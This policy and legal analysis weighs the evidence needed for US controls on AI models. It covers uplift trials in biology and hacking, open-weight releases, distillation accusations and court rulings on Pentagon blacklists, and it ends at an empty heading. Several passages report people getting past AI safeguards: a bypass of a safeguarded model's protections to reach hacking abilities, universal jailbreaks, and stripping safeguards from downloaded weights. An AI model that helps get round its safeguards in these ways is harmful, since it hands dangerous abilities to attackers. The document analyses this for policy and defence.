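The most realistic biological study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston with hardly any laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with models completed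 the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Participants with models did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent) and got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

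The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that included an expert comparison. Almost nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. An official would find a large danger by citing only this study, but a small one by citing only the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial was less conclusive, but it is closer to the harm when the finding is about people making weapons.

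Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, ran a larger study of planning. They had 527 people with limited technical education write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model that had not yet been released and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they revised an existing one.

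Only the radiological plans met that test. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 19 per cent of the biological ones. Officials can easily cite a model's expert-level answers in a finding, because anyone can read them, but in this study they were a poor guide to whether people did better with the model than without it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are predictions. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

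Studies of hacking show how quickly this evidence can go out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants were set three simulated attacks, and half of the participants were given AI models. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for technical participants. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. Models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had them.

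RAND then tried the same challenges with AI agents that were publicly available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking. The human participants had been given eight hours. These agents were available before RAND published its trial on 28 May, so the trial's finding of limited uplift was already out of date. RAND published the retest on 25 June.

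The retest has limits, since nobody was defending the simulated systems and AI also helps real defenders. But it changes what officials should measure, because the 2025 trials tested how well a person could use a model's advice, whereas an agent can do the hacking with little human help. In biology somebody still has to handle the cells, which may be one reason the laboratory results look so different.

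### Weights, and harm that nobody can undo

None of these studies compared a downloaded model with one used online. The main difference is that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often easily, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes. The right test for weights is therefore one with the safeguards off.

AISI also measured what open-weight models add, using 70 short hacking tasks and several longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the long attack as one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A long attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's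 comparable models, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

Publishing a model adds little risk if people can already download one that is equally capable, but publishing a frontier model could add a lot. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model, was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI warned that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match that jump.

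Many people argue that officials should need less evidence to control weights than to control access, because releasing weights is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release models in tiers, with more openness only after a rigorous risk assessment. The argument for needing less evidence is strongest where nobody has done that assessment, because if officials had to prove danger before acting, a developer could avoid control by not testing. Missing assessments seem to be usual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all the standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

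How much less evidence officials need depends on how long the harm would last. Suppose a control has a fixed cost C, officials think the model is dangerous with probability p, and a dangerous model would do harm worth h each month for T months. The control is worthwhile if p × h × T is greater than C. When a company offers a model online, T is the time it takes to notice and stop the misuse, say one month. For published weights, T is the time until somebody else publishes an equally capable model, because from then on the harm would have happened anyway. If that takes six months, which is within AISI's range, officials can justify controlling weights at a sixth of the probability they would need to control online access.

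Under the formula, the argument fails if an equally capable model is already available for download, because T is then zero and the permanence of the release adds nothing. If other developers are years behind, even weak evidence might be enough to justify a control. The calculation leaves out the benefits of open models, including private use and safety research, which AISI describes as real. It also treats the cost of a control as fixed, although a delay costs more the longer it lasts.

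A control on American weights would probably do little more than delay attackers, since Z.ai and DeepSeek can publish theirs regardless. AISI thinks the delay is useful, because defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. BIS gave up its standing control on weights in November 2026, so officials would need a new finding to impose another. If they based it on this delay, they would have to explain what defenders would do in those months.

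### The bypass behind the June directive

Lutnick's directive covered two products built on the same model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to selected partners. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Someone who could remove all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos. It was reasonable for the government to worry when researchers at Amazon reported getting round Fable's safeguards.

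Accounts differ on what the researchers obtained. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, describes the concern as access to unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic said the flaws it had been shown were minor and already known, although the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

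Two weeks later Anthropic published the details of its comparison with other models. GPT-5.5 had found the same vulnerabilities, as had less capable models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced the demonstration. If Anthropic's results are right, Chinese military intelligence could have got all the help shown in the report from a Chinese model, even if it had been cut off from Fable.

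Some of this disagreement would be easy to settle. Anyone with the Amazon report could check whether the flaws were new against public records of when vulnerabilities became known. An independent tester could repeat Anthropic's comparison and record how many attempts each model needed, because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is not a full substitute for one that succeeds every time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, could have done both.

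The more important test would measure how broadly the bypass works. A tester would collect hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and other public models cannot, then try them on Fable 5 using the reported bypass. If Fable failed nearly all of them, the bypass would have given users little they couldn't get elsewhere. If it completed many, the government's concern would be justified, even if the original vulnerabilities were trivial. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no results from a test like this.

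Anthropic's records could be searched for use of the bypass. The company kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, and the model had been on sale for only three days when Lutnick's letter arrived, so a search could have covered its entire history. Finding hostile users would be evidence for the second and third steps of the link, but finding none would be weaker evidence against them, because a competent intelligence service would try to look like an ordinary customer.

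Officials might instead have been worried about future bypasses. Anthropic accepts that no developer can make a model fully resistant, and expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. No tester had found one for Fable by 30 June, after thousands of hours of attempts. But a finding about the chance of a serious future failure would have been a different one, and would have applied to every safeguarded model with comparable abilities. Anthropic argued that if recalling a model over one narrow bypass became the general standard, it would halt almost all new releases by the leading companies.

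Before the department lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The decision to lift the controls doesn't show who was right in June, because officials may have concluded either that the classifier removed a real danger or that there had been little danger to remove. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the directive.

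Governments and developers have no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Officials could use these scores in a finding, but the scale would have been written by companies that sell AI models.

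### The distillation advisory

The harm from distillation is different from the harm from online access. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It recommends that American developers share intelligence about such campaigns and alter their responses to suspected ones. The advisory restricts nobody, but a future control could be based on it.

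The agencies published much more detail than Lutnick gave Anthropic. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they listed which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, adds that they described the purposes of the requests, such as improving a model's mathematics or code review. According to CyberScoop, the agencies counted millions of exchanges and billions of tokens. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes their judgment that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

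American companies had already made similar accusations. Caixin Global (2026) recounts that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more. The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so Anthropic would have needed to notice patterns across many accounts. Outsiders cannot check how it did so without its logs.

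China replied the next day. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusations baseless. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, and that American developers have disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models. It called the American position a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

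Only part of this reply disputes the facts. The argument that everybody distils does not address the specific claim that certain companies used false accounts. It is a better answer to the claim that distillation is an attack, since distillation is generally lawful and the advisory's clearest complaint is that the companies broke American providers' terms of use.

Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers vary widely. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries the Reuters investigation, describes a review of more than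 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The documents show that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

The number of exchanges alone does not show how much distillation helps a model. A few billion distilled tokens are a tiny share of the trillions used to pretrain a large model, but developers use them late in training, when a small number of good examples can have a large effect. One Shanghai team chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a large Alibaba model.

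The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without distilled answers and comparing the results. Only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models. American developers could run the experiment on a smaller model of their own, which would at least show how large the effect can be.

*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models may not keep their abilities as American companies get better at detecting distillation. If he is right, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen again as detection improves. The evidence so far is unclear. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and said it was among the world's best on several benchmarks, but critics said Moonshot had distilled that model too.

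A security finding would also need evidence that a better Chinese model leads to military harm. According to Daily Maverick (2026), the advisory said that distillation improves Chinese "military and cyberattack capabilities". The article also cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on American models' outputs. The Reuters report is more direct than the evidence for controls on rented chips, because it shows military researchers themselves using American outputs. But the researchers apparently needed only the outputs, which they could have collected themselves or got from somebody else.

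### One finding, three controls

The same finding can support one control well and another badly. Suppose officials find that a new American model can break into an ordinary company's network without expert help, and that Russian military intelligence would use it to do so. They base this on tests with the safeguards off, in which the model completed a simulated attack that no open-weight model can finish. They could ban the release of its weights, ban all foreigners from using it online, or require the provider to check customers' identities. All three controls need the same evidence that Russian officers would use the model to do harm, but the evidence needed for the other steps in the argument depends on the control.

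| Step | Ban on publishing weights | Ban on foreign access | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity gives the capability | Shown by the tests | Not shown, because the tests had no safeguards | Not shown, for the same reason |
| Russian intelligence would get it | Clear, because anyone could download it | Needs evidence that its officers could get accounts and pass the safeguards | Needs the same evidence |
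| The control would reduce the harm | Needs evidence that nobody else will soon publish an equal model | Needs evidence that they could not use another model or pose as Americans | Needs evidence that they would fail the check |

A ban on publishing weights needs the least further evidence. Officials would mainly have to estimate how long other developers would take to catch up, and they could review the ban when that time had passed.

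The ban on foreign access needs the most additional evidence. Officials would have to show that users can reach the dangerous ability despite the provider's safeguards and monitoring, and that evidence was missing in June. They would also have to consider where banned users would go. If many switched to open-weight models, they would escape the monitoring that might have caught the hostile ones.

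The case for identity checks is missing the same first step, but the checks burden ordinary users far less, so officials could reasonably accept weaker evidence for them. They are also becoming more practical. Anthropic could not verify nationality in June, but HSF Kramer notes that the company then changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data.

Whether identity checks would reduce the harm depends on how many accounts the hostile user needs. If a check stops nine in ten false identities, a company that wants 24,000 accounts for distillation has to submit about 240,000 applications, which should be expensive and easy to notice. Hackers who need only one account have to submit about ten. Identity checks are therefore a much better response to the September accusations than to a finding about cyber misuse.

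## How much proof courts have required for security blacklists

No court seems to have weighed the evidence behind a control on AI chips, model weights or online access to models. The closest cases are lawsuits over the Pentagon's lists of "Chinese military companies". Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Secretary of Defense to publish such a list every year. The June 2026 list had 188 companies, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026), including Alibaba and Baidu, which develop large AI models. The Pentagon may not sign contracts with a listed company, and from 2027 it may not buy the company's products through third parties, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

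These lawsuits are a fair guide to AI controls because the Pentagon faced the same difficulty as BIS. It had to connect a commercial technology firm to a foreign military, mostly from public sources, when the firm's products had both civilian and military uses. But the legal standards differ. Judges review section 1260H listings under the APA's ordinary tests, whereas a BIS control based on equally weak evidence would probably survive under *Changji*. The Pentagon also has to show only what a company is, not that listing it will reduce any harm, so the cases offer no guidance on the last step of the evidentiary link.

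### Xiaomi and Luokung

A 1998 law required the Pentagon to list "Communist Chinese military companies", but the Pentagon published no list until June 2020. That November President Trump barred Americans from investing in the listed companies. In January 2021 the Pentagon added Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, without giving a reason. Xiaomi's shares fell 9.5 per cent in about a month, cutting its market value by roughly $10 billion.

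The Pentagon's reason for blacklisting Xiaomi emerged only when the company sued. In a two-page memo, officials had misquoted the statute and cited two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The company was investing in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations, and its chief executive, Lei Jun, had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

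In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the Pentagon from listing Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had cited a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investment in 5G and AI. But more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the makers of an infant formula and a chili sauce, and Xiaomi's competitors also used 5G and AI in their phones. Contreras thought that if investing in these technologies were enough, the Pentagon could list any Chinese company whose technology had a military use, and perhaps American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. The government's lawyer conceded that he could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state. Two months later the Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, according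 to JD Supra.

Luokung, a Chinese mapping and navigation company, got the same result in May 2021. Officials had first listed it under a misspelled name. Their three-page memo cited five public facts: Luokung worked on AI and autonomous systems, it was developing commercial space technology with a partner, and it or its subsidiary had agreements with a state mapping agency, a state-owned company and Huawei. From the agreements with the mapping agency and the state-owned company, officials inferred a "potential affiliation" with police surveillance. Contreras (2021), in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, found that the statute required an actual affiliation and that nothing in the record supported even a potential one. According to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, Luokung dropped its suit in June, after a new executive order let Americans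 buy its shares again.

The Luokung case was about the meaning of "affiliated with" as well as thin evidence. Contreras had decided that a company was affiliated with the Chinese state only if the state effectively controlled it or the two were under common ownership or control. Partnership agreements could hardly show that, however many the Pentagon found, and its lawyer admitted that on this reading "the game is over for the government". In December 2024 Congress added affiliation to the tests in section 1260H, which now defines it as "close formal or informal association". That is much closer to the reading the government had urged in 2021. The same agreements might well be enough today, because the new definition requires less proof.

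### Hesai and the third piece of evidence

Hesai makes lidar, laser sensors that let self-driving cars map their surroundings. The Pentagon listed the company in January 2024. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon removed it and immediately listed it again for additional reasons. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the new listing.

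Friedman required the Pentagon to show that Hesai was a "military-civil fusion contributor" and that it contributed to China's defence industrial base. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian innovation to strengthen its armed forces. The Pentagon easily met the first requirement, because the statute counts any company "residing in" a military-civil fusion zone, and Hesai had built or planned sites in two industrial zones that Chinese documents described in such terms. Hesai objected that Volvo and Amazon Web Services had facilities there too. Friedman replied that a company on such a site would still need to meet the second requirement.

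The Pentagon argued that any product with both civilian and military uses counted as a contribution, while Hesai argued that only companies supplying the military contributed. Friedman rejected the Pentagon's reading because virtually every product has some military use, and Hesai's as too narrow. He settled on a product or technology with "substantial military application", whether or not the Chinese military used that company's version of it.

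To meet this test, the Pentagon relied mainly on three documents. Friedman found that two of them gave minimal support. One, Hesai's profile in a commercial database, did not contain the word "military". The other, an article from an optics website about the military uses of a laser found in some lidar products, did not mention Hesai. The third document, an article from the news site Defense One, was much better. It described lidar's military uses, particularly in autonomous vehicles, and Hesai's growing market share, and it briefly suggested a link between Hesai and a company founded to supply the Chinese army with electronics. The government's lawyer told the judge that the finding was "primarily concerned with that article".

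The original administrative record did not include the Defense One article. The Pentagon added it three weeks after Hesai filed its main brief, attributed the omission to an administrative error, and swore that officials had "directly or indirectly considered" it. Friedman called the omission perplexing but accepted the article because it supported a reason officials had already given rather than introducing a new one. He also gave some weight to two lidar projects Hesai had done with Chinese government agencies, and to Hesai's own evidence that a competitor's lidar had been found on Russian or Chinese military vehicles.

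The Defense One article was good evidence that lidar matters to armies but weak evidence about Hesai. It was enough because Friedman's test is mostly about the technology and he deferred to the Pentagon's expertise on what is useful in war. Hesai's chief executive had sworn that the company never designed its products to military specifications, but that hardly mattered under this test.

Friedman applied the same approach to the drone maker DJI in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. DroneXL (2025) reported that he found the evidence of Communist Party ownership insufficient but upheld the listing because DJI's technology had "both substantial theoretical and actual military application". DJI's policies against military use did not change his conclusion.

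### WuXi AppTec and the 5.32 per cent

In August 2026 the government lost another case, this time over a company outside computing. WuXi AppTec tests and manufactures drugs for other firms and gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from American customers. The Pentagon published a single sentence explaining why it had listed the company, based on an internal report with three findings, any one of which would have supported the listing. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared each finding with the source that officials had cited.

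| Finding | What officials wrote | What their source showed |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect ownership by the agency that oversees state-owned companies | A fund linked to AVIC, a state aviation group, owned 5.32 per cent of WuXi | WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund |
| Indirect affiliation with China's defence science agency | WuXi received approval for studies in partnership with five universities that the agency supervises | Other organisations, mostly global drug companies, applied for the approvals, and WuXi was an outside laboratory |
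| Indirect affiliation with the Chinese army | A WuXi subsidiary received approval for a study with an army hospital | The Danish company Novo Nordisk applied, and the subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories |

Boasberg called the ownership finding "flat-out wrong". By WuXi's calculation, a 5.32 per cent stake would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets, and the fund had actually bought about $200,000 worth of shares, or 0.001 per cent of the company. On the universities, he noticed that the University of Michigan had applied for one of the studies in the same document, so if an outside laboratory's role made WuXi a Chinese military company, Michigan would be one too.

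The judge was prepared to be "extremely deferential" about security risks, but he did not defer to officials' misreading of a percentage. He barred them from enforcing the listing, though he did not decide that WuXi was harmless. A small shareholding or some laboratory work might conceivably meet the statute's tests, but the Pentagon had never considered whether they did, and he could not consider it on the Pentagon's behalf. Officials may list WuXi again if they describe the evidence accurately and explain why it is enough.

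### DJI on appeal

A week later the D.C. Circuit ruled on DJI's appeal in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), upholding one of the Pentagon's findings and sending another back.

The judges upheld one finding, that DJI knowingly received assistance from China's military planning apparatus. In December 2020 a Chinese planning commission named DJI one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". According to a news article in the record, such a center "enjoys many policy benefits", including cash subsidies and lower taxes on imported equipment. DJI did not dispute the title or the commission's place in the military apparatus, but argued that the article did not show it had received any of these benefits. The judges thought it reasonable to infer that a company uses tax breaks it qualifies for, especially one that had sought many other subsidies.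 DJI's lawyers wrote in their brief that it had never received any assistance through the title, but a lawyer's assertion could not outweigh the evidence in the record.

DJI also complained that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell held the same title but were not on the list. The court answered that officials must explain a departure from an earlier decision about a similar company, but need not investigate every similar company before listing one. Anthropic's argument that GPT-5.5 could do whatever Fable did would therefore probably fail as a complaint of unequal treatment, unless officials had already examined GPT-5.5 and cleared it. It remains a good argument that cutting off Fable would achieve little, at least where a court reviews the evidence.

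The D.C. Circuit sent back the finding that DJI contributed to the Chinese defence industrial base. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon had to make this finding, so the court assumed that it did, without deciding the question. In the public version of the Pentagon's report, officials had blacked out all of that section except its heading. Friedman had filled the gap with the government's briefs and with facts from elsewhere in the report. The D.C. Circuit held that he could not do this, because a court may uphold a decision only on the agency's own grounds, and nobody reading the public version could know what those were. The blacked-out reasoning might have had nothing to do with the facts that the government's lawyers cited.

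The Pentagon had meanwhile published its June 2026 list, with new reasons for including DJI. A case normally becomes moot when no ruling could help the party that brought it. The judges held that this case was not moot on the record before them, because each year's listing might damage DJI's reputation separately and the Pentagon might again list it for the disputed reasons or without notice. It was also unclear whether the new reasons were true or sufficient. The court left the government free to show later that the case was moot.

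An AI company could use this ruling if BIS replaced one letter with another that had better grounds. The ruling would have helped Legion less, because Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, while DJI was still on a list.

### Notice and a chance to reply

On 18 August, four days after the DJI decision, Hesai won its appeal on a different ground. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that the Pentagon had violated constitutional due process by listing Hesai without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. The court did not decide whether the evidence justified the listing. No appeals court has therefore approved Friedman's test of substantial military application, and the judgment in which he set it out no longer stands.

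Due process applies only if the government takes away a protected interest, and damage to reputation alone does not count. In Hesai's case, the court relied on *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a particular woman. The notices both disgraced her and took away a right that everybody else had. Section 1260H similarly attaches a damaging label to a company and automatically excludes it from some government contracts. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted.

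DJI had also made a due process claim and lost. Its lawyers argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe when a witness before a congressional commission credited it with 90 per cent of the world's consumer drone market. They had not properly argued the point about automatic exclusion that won the case for Hesai, so the DJI decision is not authority for listing companies without notice. Anthropic has also made a due process claim, against the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk, in a dispute that is equally about the government's motives.

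Officials' duties are fairly modest. Once they have tentatively decided to list a company, they must tell it, hand over the unclassified material they intend to rely on, and accept at least a written reply before the decision becomes final. The court took these requirements from cases about foreign terrorist organisations. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), it had required the Secretary of State to meet them before a designation. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), it had found the process inadequate because the group, though allowed to submit evidence, saw the unclassified record only after the Secretary had decided.

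The Pentagon argued that national security excused it from giving Hesai notice. The court had rejected the same general argument in 2001, and held again that officials need a "particularized" reason why notice to the company in question would do harm. Courts have accepted such reasons in other cases. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away, and in 1988 the D.C. Circuit let the State Department close a foreign mission without a prior hearing because relations were so volatile. The Pentagon suggested that companies given notice might hide their ties by moving assets into new entities, but it did not explain how Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been on the list for months, would do so.

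The government also argued that the mistake was harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence it would have added. The court refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference, and WuXi's experience supports that refusal. WuXi had met Pentagon officials in 2024 and 2025, and wrote again hours before its listing to dispute the three published conclusions, but it first saw the internal report during its lawsuit. If officials had shown it the page with the 5.32 per cent figure, its finance department could have quickly explained the error.

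Hesai won, but the court followed the terrorism cases and left the listing in force while the Pentagon went back to provide the missing process.

### Secret evidence

A company's right to see the evidence against it covers only the unclassified part. Since December 2024, section 1260H has expressly let the government submit classified material to a judge without the company present. In the DJI case, the D.C. Circuit declined to read the classified explanation itself but told the district court that it could do so, and that it could decide whether DJI or its lawyers should get some form of access. DJI could therefore lose for reasons it never sees, but the judge must find those reasons in the Pentagon's report and cannot accept new ones from the Pentagon's lawyers.

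*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) also influenced the law on this. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four companies with wind-farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that screens foreign takeovers. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges read that as protecting his judgment about security, not the procedure he used to reach it.

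The government relied on no classified evidence in the Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi cases, and lost. It may have had none, or officials may have thought a few public facts would be enough. Classified evidence would probably have made the listings harder to overturn, whether or not it was sound. Boasberg found the errors about WuXi after the company's lawyers had gone through the sources line by line. If officials had made the same mistake with the 5.32 per cent in a classified report, a judge would have had to notice it without the lawyers' help.

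### A finding about one AI company or data centre

If BIS made a finding about a single AI developer and a judge could review it as in these cases, evidence that the developer's model is useful to an army would do little to support the finding, because the same is true of every strong general-purpose model. Contreras rejected that kind of reasoning about Xiaomi's 5G and AI. Friedman accepted something like it for lidar, but only alongside a separate fact about where Hesai had its sites. Officials would need a fact particular to the developer, such as an account that investigators had traced to a military user. One credible source might be enough if it contained what officials said it did.

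For a data centre operator, the particular fact would usually be who rents its chips, and officials could easily repeat the WuXi mistake. BIS interprets its 2023 control as covering an operator if one Chinese company takes more than half of the operator's computing power. A customer that provides 60 per cent of an operator's revenue may use less than half of its computing power, because the customer may pay more per chip or also pay for storage and support.

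Under ECRA, a company could use the rulings on evidence only as arguments. The ruling on notice could matter more because it rests on the Constitution, and the court in *Ralls* heard such a claim despite a statutory ban on review. Anthropic, which had about 90 minutes to comply with Lutnick's letter, could have argued that the letter singled it out and took away a freedom its competitors kept, and that a senior official damaged its reputation by blaming its "recklessness". The government would have replied that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, as the Supreme Court held in 1904, and that a licence requirement does not brand anyone as hostile. No court has decided between these arguments. A Malaysian data centre operator with no presence in the United States would have a harder time, because foreign entities generally need some connection to the country to claim due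 process.

BIS would sometimes have a good reason to act before giving notice. An operator suspected of smuggling could move its chips overnight, just as the yacht's owner could have sailed away. A developer about to publish dangerous weights could do so within the hour, and the release could not be undone. The reason for acting first in June is harder to see. Private notice to Anthropic would not have alerted foreign users, and officials could have asked it to suspend access for a few days while it answered.

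A company with a winning case may still not get relief in time. Judge Contreras blocked Xiaomi's listing 42 days after it sued, and Judge Boasberg blocked WuXi's after 57 days. Hesai waited 27 months. The controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, which is shorter than any of these waits.

Courts may next test evidence about an AI developer. Alibaba sued over its listing in June 2026. On 26 October a federal judge in San Jose stopped the Pentagon from refusing to deal with companies that share Alibaba's lobbyists, but did not rule on the listing, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) reports that the court wants to examine the administrative record first. That record should end in June. The government's accusation that Alibaba distilled American models came in September,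 so government lawyers could not ordinarily use it to defend the listing, though the Pentagon could cite it in the next listing.

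## Whether the stated reason is the real one

The companies on the Pentagon's Chinese lists mostly argued that the evidence against them was weak, and the judges decided those cases without asking whether officials had some other motive. But a finding can be well supported and still not be the real reason for a control. For example, a landlord who wants to get rid of a tenant for complaining may evict them over an actual breach of the lease. Lawyers call this kind of stated reason a pretext. A company that fixes the problem named in an honest finding can expect the control to end, but fixing the problem named in a pretext won't end it.

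### Two opinions by the same Chief Justice

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a proclamation restricting travel to the United States from eight countries, six of them mainly Muslim. President Trump's stated reason was that their governments did not share enough information for American officials to vet travellers, or that their nationals posed other risks. The challengers pointed out that he had called during his campaign for a complete ban on Muslims entering the country. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, assumed that judges could consider such statements as well as the proclamation itself. But he asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the security aim, and found that it was, partly because several agencies had reviewed the countries' procedures first.

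A year later the Court decided *Department of Commerce v. New York*. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Roberts wrote that Ross's choice was reasonable on the evidence, but he joined a different group of four justices in setting it aside because the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". He accepted that officials may arrive with a policy in mind and may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one, but in this case the stated reason had apparently played almost no part in the decision.

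The two cases can be distinguished on technical grounds. In *Hawaii* the challengers made a constitutional claim against a president's decision about the border. Ross headed an agency, and the APA requires agencies to explain their decisions. But a Defense Secretary who cites national security while using a statute that allows APA review falls between the two. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that neither case settles how closely a court should look when an agency uses a security power to impose a legal penalty.

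### The dispute over two uses of Claude

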